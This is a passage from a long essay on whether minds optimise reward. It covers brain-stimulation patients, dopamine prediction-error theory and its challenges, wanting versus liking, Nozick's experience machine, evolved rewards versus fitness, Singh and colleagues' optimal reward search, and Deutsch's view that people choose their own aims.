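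Other surgeons had trouble repeating some of Heath's results. He had reported immediate pain relief from septal stimulation, but *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* records that Gol achieved pain control in only one of six patients in 1966. *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* lists reported effects of septal stimulation ranging from well-being and relaxation to flushing and nausea. These findings make it risky to treat B-19 as typical, but they don't show that he felt no pleasure, since pain relief is a different effect and his electrodes may have been in a different place.

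The woman's case seems more informative than B-19's because she asked people to take the stimulator away. Someone who cared only about the sensation would have had no reason to do that. She apparently had other aims but could not act on them for long.

### Deriving the prediction error

Electrodes showed that the brain contains something that can drive learning, but not what it computes. Neuroscientists found a candidate in reinforcement learning. The value of a situation is the expected sum of discounted future rewards, and this sum can be split after its first term:

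R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … = R₁ + γ(R₂ + γR₃ + …)

The bracket contains the total from the next situation onwards. If V(s) is the value of the present situation s, and s′ is the situation that follows it, accurate values must therefore satisfy

V(s) = E[R + γV(s′)]

where R is the reward received on the way from s to s′. A learner whose values are still inaccurate can compare the two sides after a single step, without waiting to see how everything turns out. The difference is the temporal-difference error, written δ (delta):

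δ = R + γV(s′) − V(s)

The learner then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new one:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

Here α (alpha) is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced the method to psychology and biology in the early 1980s, drawing on data about how animals learn to predict.

The parent at the sickbed began the night with a value of 4.58. Suppose the fever breaks halfway through and recovery becomes certain. The parent still faces half a night in the chair, at −1, followed by a reward of 10, so the value at that point is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. The error for the first half of the night is −1 + 0.9 × 8 − 4.58 = 1.62. The error is positive because the prospects have improved, even though the parent has so far had only discomfort.

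In a simpler case, closer to laboratory experiments, a light comes on at unpredictable times and juice worth 1 follows it. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 1. The value of waiting for the light stays at 0, and the light's own value starts at 0.

| Trial | Light's value before | Error when the light appears | Error when juice is due | Light's value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
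| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4, no juice | 0.875 | 0.875 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |

On the first trial the juice is a complete surprise, so the error is 1 and the light's value rises by half of that. After the third trial the light's value is 0.875. If the juice then fails to arrive, the error is 0 − 0.875 = −0.875, and the light loses half its value.

### Dopamine neurons and the error

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) argued in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* that certain neurons in the midbrain broadcast this error by releasing dopamine, a chemical messenger, into areas involved in motivation and action. In the experiments they reviewed, a monkey learned to touch a lever when a small light came on and got a drop of fruit juice for doing so.

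Before training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived, like the error of 1 on the first trial in the table. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. The model reaches the same state after many trials, when the light's value is close to 1 and the juice produces almost no error. Hollerman and Schultz (1998) found that the response to reward shrank gradually as the monkeys learned. When a trained monkey got no juice, the neurons' firing fell below its resting rate when the juice was due, which matches the model's error of −0.875.

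This drop came more than a second after the light, with nothing in the room to mark the time. The table leaves out this timing problem. Schultz and colleagues handled it by giving the model a separate adjustable weight for each moment after the light, but said that virtually nothing was known about how the brain represents such intervals.

Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons responded in these ways, and they responded alike to apple and juice. The signal therefore resembles a single number for how much better or worse things are than predicted, and it does not identify what has improved. Schultz and colleagues warned that an animal with only this signal might learn to approach food when thirsty. They supposed that other brain structures identify the reward.

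In 2013, Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested whether dopamine causes learning, which recordings alone can't show. They used an effect called blocking. If a rat has learned that one cue predicts sugar, and the experimenter adds a second cue, the rat learns little about the second, because it already expects the sugar and the prediction error is near zero. When the experimenters used light to activate the rats' dopamine neurons as the expected sugar arrived, the rats did learn about the second cue. The artificial dopamine signal had apparently acted as a prediction error.

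If this account is right, the popular idea that people live to maximise dopamine confuses reward with prediction error. A dopamine burst signals an error in prediction, and once predictions are accurate the average error is zero, however good or bad life is. An agent that wanted as many bursts as possible would need repeated pleasant surprises, which it could not reliably get from more of what it expected. The model takes reward as a separate input and does not explain where it comes from. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, attributes it to innate circuits outside the parts of the brain that learn, while other researchers have evidence that reaching an arbitrary goal can act as a reward.

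The equation may also explain why electrodes and drugs are so compelling. If each press produces an error of 1 whatever the rat expects, a learning rate of 0.5 means the value of pressing rises by 0.5 every time and never levels off. David Redish proposed this as a model of addiction in 2004. It predicts that cocaine should prevent blocking, since the drug would always seem better than expected. Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in rats in 2007 and found that blocking still occurred. Drugs may still distort the error, but Redish's simple model is probably wrong.

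### Challenges to the prediction-error account

Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Mohan Namboodiri and colleagues directly challenged the prediction-error theory in 2022. They proposed that animals learn mainly by looking back from an important event, such as the arrival of sugar, to work out which earlier events precede it more often than chance. On their account, dopamine signals that an event has a cause worth learning about. They measured dopamine release in mice in eleven tests where the two theories predict different results. In one, mice new to sugar solution received drops of it at random times. Under the prediction-error theory, the dopamine response should have been large from the start because the drops were unpredictable, but it began small and grew with experience. They concluded that dopamine conveys causal associations rather than prediction errors.

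A defender of prediction errors could answer that inexperienced mice first have to learn to detect the drop and recognise it as sugar. Jeong and colleagues also tested a prediction of some versions of temporal-difference learning, that the error moves gradually from the reward back to the cue during training. They did not see this shift, but Ryunosuke Amo and colleagues had reported one like it in mice the same year.

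Luke Coddington, Sarah Lindo and Joshua Dudman challenged a different part of the theory in 2023. They filmed the faces and bodies of thirsty mice learning that a sound predicted water. Mice with larger dopamine responses to the first rewards later developed better-adapted behaviour, but those early responses did not predict how strongly dopamine would come to respond to the sound. The researchers also stimulated dopamine neurons at realistic strengths. The effects did not fit the idea that dopamine updates values, and a model that learned a policy directly fitted better. In this model, dopamine set how fast the animal learned rather than serving as the error it learned from.

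Such an animal would have good habits without trying to increase any inner quantity, so the shaping claim could be true of it while the signal claim was false.

Some later evidence supports temporal-difference learning. In a 2025 experiment by Lechen Qian, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues, mice learned that an odour predicted water and then began to receive extra water. If the extra water came without warning, the mice licked less at the odour and their dopamine response to it fell. If a second odour signalled the extra water, neither changed. The looking-back theory predicted the wrong result, while a temporal-difference model predicted the right one, but only if it represented the intervals between trials in a suitable way. A theorist who can choose that representation freely can fit many results. However, neural networks trained on the same task developed similar representations by themselves,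 which makes the choice look less arbitrary.

Dennis Burke and colleagues in Namboodiri's group found that when they spaced rewards ten times further apart in time, mice needed about a tenth as many to learn what a cue meant. The group's theory predicts this scaling, but a standard model that learns a fixed amount per trial does not.

Other recent work suggests that dopamine carries several signals. Paul Masset and colleagues reported in 2025 that different dopamine neurons discount the future at different rates, so together they carry more information than a single number could. Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues reported that year that dopamine in the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, signals how unexpected an action is, regardless of the reward it brings. This signal appears to strengthen actions that an animal has often repeated in a given situation. The finding resembles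 Thorndike's law of exercise and counts against the claim that reward alone shapes behaviour.

Prediction error remains the usual starting point. In May 2026, De Font-Reaulx still described dopamine activity as encoding it. Some dopamine signals seem to behave much like temporal-difference errors in many tasks, but researchers do not seem to agree on whether the brain computes these errors in the way the equation describes.

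### Wanting without liking

Heath's narcoleptic patient pressed a button that often left him impatient and anxious, which is puzzling if reward just means pleasure. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, offered an explanation. They argued that dopamine gives rewards and their cues incentive salience, which makes an animal notice, approach and work for them. They call this "wanting", in quotation marks, to distinguish it from a considered desire. They denied that dopamine produces pleasure or that animals need it to learn about rewards.

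Researchers film an animal's face to measure pleasure without relying on its choices. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. Berridge and Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in some rats' brains. These rats would have starved without tube feeding, yet they licked their lips at sugar as much as other rats did and could still learn to dislike a taste. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein had found in 1991 that electrical current to the hypothalamus made rats eat eagerly, but the rats showed no more enjoyment of the food and, if anything, gaped more.

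Pleasure seems to depend on a different and smaller system. Berridge Lab's *Neuroscience of Liking and Wanting* describes "hedonic hotspots" that add pleasure to sensations, each about a cubic millimetre in rats. Injecting one of these spots with a drug that acts like the brain's own opioids can double how much a rat licks its lips at the taste of sugar. Dopamine drugs in the same spot make the rat eat more but do not change its facial expression.

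Results in people are consistent with this. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) reports that a drug that raises dopamine does not increase ordinary people's ratings of pleasure. When amphetamine raises dopamine, the size of the increase correlates with how much people say they want more of the drug, but only poorly with how much they say they like it. Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger (2018), in *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*, blocked people's opioid receptors and showed them erotic pictures and symbols of money. The block reduced pleasure, more for the pictures than for the symbols. It also lowered activity in several brain areas when the reward appeared, but not while people were waiting for it.

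Berridge and Kringelbach (2008), in *Affective neuroscience of pleasure*, use the distinction to reconsider the electrode patients. B-19 certainly wanted to press, and he felt aroused, but the electrode itself may not have given him much pleasure. Heath reported that it did, so this reading is uncertain, but it would explain why frantic pressing and disappointment occur together in several cases.

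The signal claim therefore needs to be more specific. Someone might pursue the pleasure that opioid hotspots help to produce, which would be a recognisable form of hedonism. It is harder to imagine anyone pursuing incentive salience, which is the pull a thing has on a person, not something the person gets by obtaining it. Turner left open how pleasure relates to the brain's learning signals. The evidence suggests that they usually occur together but researchers can separate them, so a person who chooses pleasure over pizza is not thereby choosing a dopamine signal.

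"Wanting" can also change without new learning. Mike Robinson and Berridge showed this in 2013 with a lever that had only signalled a squirt of disgustingly salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats learned to avoid it. The experimenters then gave them drugs that made them crave salt, and the rats immediately approached and nibbled the lever, before they had ever tasted the salt as pleasant. A value learned only from past prediction errors would still have been negative. The brain evidently combines what it has learned about the world with the body's current needs.

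### Planning and habit

Dolan and Dayan describe an experiment in which rats learned to press for salt before they needed it. These rats pose a similar problem for learning from stored values. An animal could solve the problem by planning, using a model of what leads to what. In 2011, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues designed a task to separate planning from habit in people.

On each trial, a participant chooses between two symbols. One leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and the other does the reverse. On the second screen, the participant chooses again and may win money. The odds of winning drift slowly so that there is always something to learn.

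The useful trials are the ones with an unusual transition. If a participant picks the "pink" symbol, lands on the blue screen by chance and wins, a learner that just strengthens rewarded actions should pick it again, but a planner should switch to the "blue" symbol, which is more likely to lead back to the blue screen. If the best option on the blue screen wins 60% of the time and the best on the pink screen 30%, the planner can calculate that the "blue" symbol gives a 51% chance of winning (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3) and the "pink" symbol 39% (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6).

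Daw and colleagues found that their 17 participants used both habit and planning. Winning made people more likely to repeat a choice, but the effect depended on whether the transition had been the usual one. Brain scans showed that activity in the striatum, which resembles a prediction error, also reflected both. This was surprising because most theorists had linked that signal to habit. In 2020, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare reported that people who received fuller instructions planned almost all the time, so some of the apparent habit may have been confusion about the rules.

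Participants in this task planned in order to win money, so planning does not free people from reward. But it does let them foresee the possibility of self-stimulation and decide whether to seek or avoid it. An animal that acts only from habit can start self-stimulating only after discovering it by chance, as Olds's rats did.

De Font-Reaulx suggests that a planner might avoid it because reward signals are evidence about something else, which he calls basic value, and the mind aims at basic value rather than the signal. He compares this with vision. The brain uses signals from the retina to judge how far away an object is, but the judgement is about the object, not the retina. Someone who knows that an electrode is producing their reward can treat it as misleading evidence, just as someone who learns that a picture is an optical illusion can discount what they see. Reflection can also change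 a value directly, as when a person who wants a doughnut reads that it has 600 calories and wants it less.

This fits the woman who asked for help limiting her access to the stimulator. It fits less well with her demanding it back, though an optical illusion also still looks real to someone who knows about it. The main difficulty is that nobody can measure basic value independently of what people end up wanting. De Font-Reaulx defines it by its role in regulating motivation, and does not claim that it corresponds to anything outside the mind. Until someone finds an independent measure, his theory can more easily explain why people resist wireheading than predict who will.

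### The experience machine

Robert Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) whether people would plug into a machine that could give them any experience they liked. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, convinced that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought that most people would refuse. He argued that people want to do certain things and not just feel as if they were doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality that no one has made up for them.

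If he was right, most people are not reward optimisers, at least where the reward is experience. The parent's choice between a drug that brings relief and a recovery the parent never hears about has much the same structure. But people may refuse the machine for other reasons. They might doubt that it would work, dislike the tank, feel obliged to their families, or have a status quo bias, a preference for their current situation.

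Felipe De Brigard tested for this bias in 2010 by reversing the question. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been connected to an experience machine by mistake all their lives, and that they could now stay connected or return to reality. When he told them nothing about their real life, 46% said they would stay. That rose to 87% when he told them they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and was 50% when he told them they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

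If contact with reality outweighed everything else, few people should have stayed even when the alternative was prison. Most people should have left for Monaco if they cared only about the quality of their experiences, but half stayed. The simplest explanation is that many people want to keep the life they know. This weakens Nozick's argument, because the same preference would make them refuse his machine whatever they thought about reality. It does not show that they prefer feelings to the things that cause them, since someone who stays may be attached to particular friends and projects and may find it hard to think of them as unreal.

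In a 2014 paper, Dan Weijers tried to remove more of the bias. He first gave people a version of Nozick's original question, and 84% refused the machine. He then asked about a stranger who had unknowingly been switched between reality and a machine, spending half his life in each, and had enjoyed himself much more in the machine. Respondents had to say which would be better for the stranger from then on, ignoring the effects on anyone else. This time 55% chose the machine and 45% chose reality. Most of the resistance to Nozick's machine therefore seems to come from something other than a settled preference for reality, though a large minority still preferred reality when they knew it would be less enjoyable.

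Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found in 2018 that the method of delivery matters too. In their study, 29% of people would connect to an experience machine, while 53% would take a pill that gave them similarly pleasant experiences. Someone who takes the pill still lives among real people, so the difference might reflect a desire for contact with reality as well as a dislike of tanks and electrodes.

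A defender of the signal claim can still say that the thought of the tank is unpleasant, so people who refuse it are following reward when they choose. As with Premack's pinball, testing this would require measuring the discomfort first and using it to predict who will refuse.

All of these answers also come from people who have never felt what such a machine would offer. Olds's rats showed no interest in the lever until they had received the current, and the woman with the thalamic electrode had agreed to it to treat pain. People's answers are reasonable evidence about what they value now, but much poorer evidence about what they would do after a week connected to the machine.

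## Why evolved rewards differ from reproductive success, 1976 to 2010

The prediction-error model describes how an animal learns from reward, but not why sweetness or a child's recovery is rewarding. The usual explanation is natural selection. Animals that found ripe fruit rewarding ate more of it and, on average, left more offspring. This raises the question of why selection did not make offspring themselves the reward and leave each animal to work out that eating fruit helps it have them.

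Animals can taste sweetness immediately, but they cannot sense their own fitness. A taste for sweetness can spread as long as eating sweet food is associated with better reproduction on average over many generations.

*Adaptiveness and Adaptation* (Symons, 1990) discusses a possible example, Margie Profet's proposal that pregnancy sickness protects the embryo from toxins in food. Toxic foods often taste bitter or smell pungent, so a temporary disgust at those tastes and smells would keep a pregnant woman away from many of them, even if she knew nothing about toxins or embryos.

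### Executing adaptations or maximising fitness

An adaptation is a feature that spread because it helped ancestors reproduce. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, argue that people are "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". To explain why someone salts their eggs, they would ask what evolved preference for salt the person has, if any, and how it matched the need for salt and its availability in the Pleistocene, when most distinctively human adaptations took shape. They see no point in asking how salting the eggs increases the person's fitness. They think some psychological mechanisms pursue goals, such as staying warm or protecting an infant, but none pursues fitness. Symons compares a general rule to maximise fitness with a chess program that contains only the rule "win".

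Many human behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour affects survival and reproduction in particular environments, disagreed. Austin Hughes argued in 1987 that biologists should explain widespread behaviour by its current contribution to fitness, not its past advantages. Robin Dunbar suggested in 1988 that varied social customs could all express one rule, such as rearing as many offspring to maturity as possible. Neither claim requires people to consciously want descendants. Paul Turke proposed that consciousness lets people imagine social situations before they arise, which would help them cope with conditions their ancestors never met.

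Behavioural ecologists had evidence that behaviour often correlates with reproductive success. Napoleon Chagnon reported in 1988 that among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, men who had killed had more children on average than men of similar age who had not. John and Stamati Crook concluded from Tibetan family records that polyandry, in which a woman has several husbands, raised fitness under certain conditions.

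Symons did not think such findings reveal much about the mind. The conditions the Crooks described included landlords, taxation and monasteries, which are all too recent for selection to have shaped a specific response to them. Counting offspring can also mislead. Even if fever helps the body fight infection, the people with the highest fevers may have the fewest children because they were the most seriously ill.

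Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, add that behaviour suited to past conditions will still raise fitness wherever the relevant conditions have not changed. Both theories therefore predict much adaptive behaviour in traditional societies, so the Yanomamö and Tibetan results do not favour either. The predictions differ when conditions change so that a cue is no longer correlated with fitness, a situation biologists call evolutionary mismatch.

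Tooby and Cosmides define an adaptation's "environment of evolutionary adaptedness" as a statistical summary of the conditions that shaped it, weighted by how often they occurred and how much they affected fitness. It is not a particular place, such as the African savannah, and the one for the eye differs from the one for language.

Their example of mismatch is the Israeli kibbutz, where unrelated children grew up together in small groups. They suppose that people have a mechanism for avoiding incest that reduces sexual interest in anyone they lived with closely in early childhood. In ancestral families those companions were usually siblings. In the kibbutz they were suitable partners, yet when Joseph Shepher examined nearly 2,800 marriages in 1971, he found none between people who had shared a group throughout their first six years. Growing up together apparently reduced their sexual interest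 in each other even though they were unrelated. The evidence is less clear than it once seemed, because Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai interviewed people raised in kibbutzim in 2009 and many recalled being attracted to members of their group.

### Contraception, family size and sugar

Contraception is a larger test because it separates sex from conception. If people mainly execute adaptations, they may keep seeking sex, status and comfort while having few children. If they instead track fitness flexibly, they should use contraception only when it leaves them with more descendants in the long run, for example by letting them invest more in each child.

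The United Nations estimated in 2024 that women worldwide were having an average of 2.25 children, down from about five in the 1960s. South Korea's rate in 2023 was 0.72, about a third of what a population needs to replace itself without immigration. Symons pointed out in 1990 that most people in industrial societies knowingly have far fewer children than they could. They know couples of ordinary means who have very large families, and few copy them. A man who tried to maximise his reproductive success should also be eager to donate to a sperm bank, yet many clinics have to pay donors.

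In a 1995 study of 7,107 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, Hillard Kaplan and colleagues found that the men with the most children also had the most grandchildren, even though children from smaller families got more education and earned more. This counts against the reply a behavioural ecologist might make, that a small family may produce more grandchildren. Anna Goodman and colleagues reached a similar result in 2012 by following the descendants of 14,000 Swedes born in the early twentieth century. Having fewer children improved the descendants' social position but reduced the number of descendants.

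These studies are strong evidence against the idea that people adjust their family size to maximise fitness in modern conditions, but they do not show which adaptations produce small families. Modern contraceptives can't be the whole explanation, because French couples began to limit births in the late eighteenth century. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that parents evolved to invest in their children's skills and that modern labour markets reward this investment without the limit that traditional life imposed. Their proposal can be tested, unlike a bare claim of "mismatch", which anyone could make about any behaviour that lowers fitness. Kaplan and the other researchers were themselves behavioural ecologists who tested and rejected an assumption of their own field.

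Sugar allows a more direct comparison between a cue, sweetness, and what it used to indicate. The anthropologist Sidney Mintz estimated that England's annual sugar consumption rose from about 4 pounds a head in the first decade of the 1700s to 18 pounds a century later. Sugar had become cheap, and people did not lose their taste for it as they ate more. The LessWrong page *adaptation executors* notes that if taste tracked fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients might start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant.

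The harm from a poor diet does not prove that evolved rewards differ from reproductive success, because much of it comes late in life, when it has little effect on the number of descendants. Saccharin provides clearer evidence. Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby found in 1950 that hungry rats would learn a task to get it, although it contains no usable energy, so they were evidently responding to the taste. But in 2008 Ivan de Araujo and colleagues found that mice that could not taste sweetness still came to prefer sugar water, apparently because their bodies detected the calories. The brain can therefore check one sign of food against another, though calories are also only a sign of fitness.

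Symons argued that new environments are useful natural experiments. He cited a study of the Efe, hunter-gatherers in the Ituri Forest of central Africa, who had recently acquired tobacco and cannabis. Some men walked four and a half hours to a village, worked two hours for a twelve-hour supply, and walked back the same day. Smokers ended up with fewer possessions, and men with fewer possessions were less likely to marry. Anyone who thinks people maximise fitness has to find some hidden benefit in smoking. Symons saw no reason to expect one, and thought that the drugs' effects on the brain could show how its evolved mechanisms work.

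### Searching for the best reward function

Tooby and Cosmides gave reasons to expect evolved goals to differ from fitness, but they did not calculate which goals would do best. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this into a mathematical problem. They took a learning agent as given and searched for the reward function that would lead it to the highest fitness:

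r* = arg max E[F(h)], over all r in R

Here R is the set of possible reward functions, and r is one of them. An environment is drawn at random, the agent spends its life there learning from r, and h is the complete history of that life. F(h) is the history's fitness. E averages this fitness over environments and chance events within a life, and "arg max" selects the r with the highest average, which is the optimal reward function, r*.

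The formula describes two searches, one inside the other. In the inner search, the agent looks for behaviour that earns reward during its life, without access to F. The outer search represents evolution and compares whole lives by F. One candidate in R is the fitness-based reward function, which gives reward exactly when fitness rises. The optimal function always does at least as well as this one, because the search could have chosen it, though another function may do better.

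In their Hungry-Thirsty simulation, an agent moves around a six-by-six grid divided by walls into four rooms. Food is in one corner and water in another, and their positions change only between lives. Fitness rises by 1 for each time step in which the agent is not hungry. Drinking does not directly increase fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After drinking, the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

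Singh and colleagues compared 3,240 reward functions in agents that lived for 75,000 steps. Many led to higher fitness than the best fitness-based function, and all of these penalised thirst. The best function gave a hungry agent a reward of −0.05 per step if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not. A much larger penalty for thirst lowered fitness because the agent drank so often that it had too little time to eat.

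An agent with the fitness-based function can in principle learn the value of water, because drinking eventually leads to eating. But that value has to spread back through many steps by trial and error, which uses up part of the agent's lifetime. A penalty for thirst gives the agent useful information immediately. Since every environment has water and every agent needs it, the outer search can build the value of water into the reward function. It can't do the same for the water's location, which each agent must learn for itself.

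The best reward differs from fitness because the learner has limits. An agent with unlimited time, in an unchanging world that it could represent accurately, would do as well as possible with the fitness-based reward. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, cites a similar argument made in 2006 by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels. Samuelson and Swinkels concluded that an agent who fully understood the world would do best by simply maximising its expected number of descendants. Without that understanding, selection can favour agents who also value intermediate activities such as eating and sex.

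### Curiosity as a primary reward

Harlow's monkeys took puzzles apart without a food reward. Psychologists long debated whether animals learn such interests by associating them with food or comfort. Singh and colleagues thought the evidence favoured an innate source, partly because children begin exploring soon after birth. Their next simulations show how selection could produce an innate source.

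In the Boxes simulation, the agent gains fitness by eating food from two boxes. It has to open a closed box and eat on the next step, before the food escapes. In one version, the boxes stay empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so the agent cannot gain any fitness in that time.

The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 at the moment a box was half open and −0.05 the rest of the time. Opening a box therefore briefly reduced the penalty, whether or not the box contained food. Agents with this function spent the first half of their lives opening boxes, which an observer would probably have called play. When food appeared, they already knew how to get it. Agents with the best fitness-based function had to learn this after step 10,000, and were less successful.

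A foraging simulation comes closer to curiosity. A worm lies at the end of one of three short corridors, and the agent cannot see it from a distance. After the agent eats it, a new worm appears in one of the other two corridors. This agent plans ahead using a model of the world that it learns from experience. The model is defective because it keeps no record of where the agent has just been and predicts food where the agent found food before.

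Singh and colleagues gave the agent one reward for eating and another for novelty, and searched for the best weights. The novelty reward was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. It is 0 for an action repeated immediately and 0.9 for one the agent last took ten steps ago. Each life lasted 10,000 steps, and the results are averages over 200 simulated environments:

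| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating usually got stuck after following its faulty model, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. With the best weights, repeating an action last taken ten steps earlier earned a reward of about 0.89 (0.989 × 0.9), around six times the reward for eating. The agent with these weights therefore kept searching all the corridors and found hundreds of worms, even though its model was no better.

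The novelty reward in this simulation is a primary reward. The agent values novelty throughout its life, whether or not novelty has led it to food. Singh and colleagues infer that no sharp line separates intrinsic motives from other motives. Sex and childhood play both only predict reproductive success, though sex is more closely linked to it.

The simulations do not show that human curiosity evolved this way. The researchers chose which features the reward functions could include, so the search could find a reward for novelty only because they had made one available. They also tried the possibilities systematically rather than simulating a breeding population. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010) used a method modelled on evolution, in which programs vary and compete, and also found reward functions that produced better learning than the task's own reward. This makes it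 less likely that the advantage depends on one search method.

Much of what people do has no obvious connection with food, sex or safety, so the event claim is more plausible if exploration is among the rewarding events. But including exploration also makes the claim harder to test, because almost any activity offers some novelty. The framework helps a little, because researchers can use it to predict which rewards selection should favour for a given learner before they look at the learner's behaviour.

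### The evolutionary argument against hedonism

Singh and colleagues assumed an agent that learns from reward and asked what should produce that reward. In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson asked whether selection would make an animal care only about its own pleasure and pain. They used parental care as their test case because a parent's help clearly affects fitness.

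A purely hedonistic parent wants to help a child only as a way of feeling better. The parent must notice that the child needs help, feel distressed, and believe that helping will relieve the distress. A parent with an ultimate desire for the child's welfare can go straight from noticing the need to wanting to help. Sober and Wilson compared these two kinds of motivation by asking whether evolution could have produced each, how much energy each would use, and how reliably each would lead to care.

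They saw no reason why an ultimate desire for a child's welfare should have been unavailable to natural selection, since a hedonistic parent must already be able to think about the child's welfare and want it as a means to pleasure or to avoiding pain. They also did not think the desire would use much more energy, so they based their argument on reliability.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a child's need distresses the parent 90% of the time, and that a parent helps in 90% of cases once the relevant motive is active. A parent who relies on distress will help in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases, compared with 90% for a parent whose desire to help responds directly to the need. A parent with both motives will help in 1 − 0.1 × 0.19 = 98.1% of cases, if the two fail independently. Sober and Wilson thought evolution was most likely to have produced parents with both motives, because one can lead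 to care when the other fails.

The philosopher Stephen Stich replied in 2007 that the hedonistic arrangement need not be so unreliable. If the parent's belief that helping brings relief were an ordinary one, it could change with experience or lead the parent to look for easier relief. But selection might have made this belief innate and isolated it from other evidence, as some psychologists think it did with infants' expectations about how objects move. Selection might also have made the link between a child's need and a parent's distress very strong. Stich argued that the evolutionary considerations do not decide whether people are hedonists.

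His reply weakens the argument, because selection has to work with the variation that exists and often produces a roundabout mechanism that works well enough. Armin Schulz suggested in 2011 that a better argument might come from efficiency, since a parent who wants the child to be well doesn't have to work out what will feel best. It is unclear whether that saving was large enough to matter.

Stich's hedonist behaves less like a reward optimiser as the hedonistic mechanism becomes more reliable. If a parent can't stop believing that only helping the child brings relief, the parent will ignore a drug that offers the same relief and go on caring for the child. In Turner's test, this parent would choose the child's recovery, just as an altruistic parent would.

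### Rebelling against genes

Richard Dawkins ended the first edition of *The Selfish Gene* (1976) by claiming that "We, alone on earth, can rebel against the tyranny of the selfish replicators." The replicators are genes and memes, his term for ideas and habits that spread by imitation. He thought conscious foresight lets people reject short-term selfish advantages, and they might even deliberately cultivate disinterested altruism.

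Critics asked how people could rebel against genes that had built their brains. Dawkins answered in the 1989 edition of *The Selfish Gene* that genes have a statistical influence on behaviour, which other influences can override. He pointed out that people already rebel in a small way whenever they use contraception.

The psychologist Keith Stanovich developed the idea in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004). He divided the mind into fast, automatic systems and a slower analytic system that can override them. The automatic systems give fixed responses that served the genes in the past. The analytic system has more general goals, so its choices are more likely to serve the person's interests when these conflict with reproduction. Stanovich criticised evolutionary psychologists for treating a response as rational because it once raised fitness. A person who wants to stay healthy has no reason to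 eat a third doughnut just because ancestors who craved fat and sugar left more children.

Stanovich thought escaping the genes was only part of the task, because people can also serve memes that do them no good. He asked people to evaluate their desires against their other desires and values, as a smoker does when he wishes he didn't want cigarettes. Since nobody can examine all their values at once, he compared the process to repairing a ship at sea, where the crew must stand on some planks while replacing others.

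Neither author's claim settles whether people can rebel against evolved reward. Ainslie (2024), in *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, notes that birth control can increase people's welfare while reducing their number of offspring. He thinks that people experience welfare as a pattern of reward, and that the connection between reward and fitness is purely historical. A couple who use contraception keep the pleasure of sex without having another child, so they may be rebelling against their genes while doing exactly what their evolved rewards favour. In experiments that followed Olds's, rats starved while pressing a lever for electrical current. They acted against their own reproductive success, but they were still pursuing reward.

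Stanovich's analytic system might also just be a good planner. Someone who turns down a doughnut may expect more reward from being healthy later, much as the parent in the earlier example sits up all night when γ is 0.9. Ainslie describes self-control in roughly this way. He argues that addictive and ordinary goals depend on the same brain process, but that people prefer the addictive ones only temporarily.

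Hunger strikers and people who give a kidney to a stranger are harder to explain by primary reward. Ainslie would say that beliefs can produce reward in a person's imagination without any external event, so a cause can become a rewarding goal in its own right. This may be true, but an imagined reward needs the same kind of independent evidence as Premack's pinball. Singh and colleagues' results suggest another possible explanation for some cases, such as a scientist who has no children in order to do research. The scientist might be following a reward for exploration that once helped ancestors find food.

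A person would clearly be rebelling against reward only if they expected one option to bring more reward overall, including any pride or relief from guilt, and still reliably chose another. The woman who asked others to limit her access to her brain stimulator may come close, since she knew how strongly it rewarded her. But she was losing her health and family life, and may have expected more reward in the long run without the stimulator.

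## Deutsch's argument that people choose their own aims, 2011 to 2026

Dawkins and Stanovich thought people could rebel against aims their genes had given them. The Oxford physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, goes further. He thinks people invent their aims by guesswork and improve them through criticism, as scientists do with theories, and that nothing fixes those aims in advance. He made the case in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), in a 2012 essay for *Aeon Magazine*, and in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019). Many of his examples concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a program that could think about anything a person can. He argues that such a program would be a person, so he intends his claims about its aims to apply to people too.

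### Universal explainers

Deutsch calls people "universal explainers". According to a Fourmilab review of his 2011 book, people can in principle explain everything, either by persisting with guesses and criticism or by building the instruments and computers they need.

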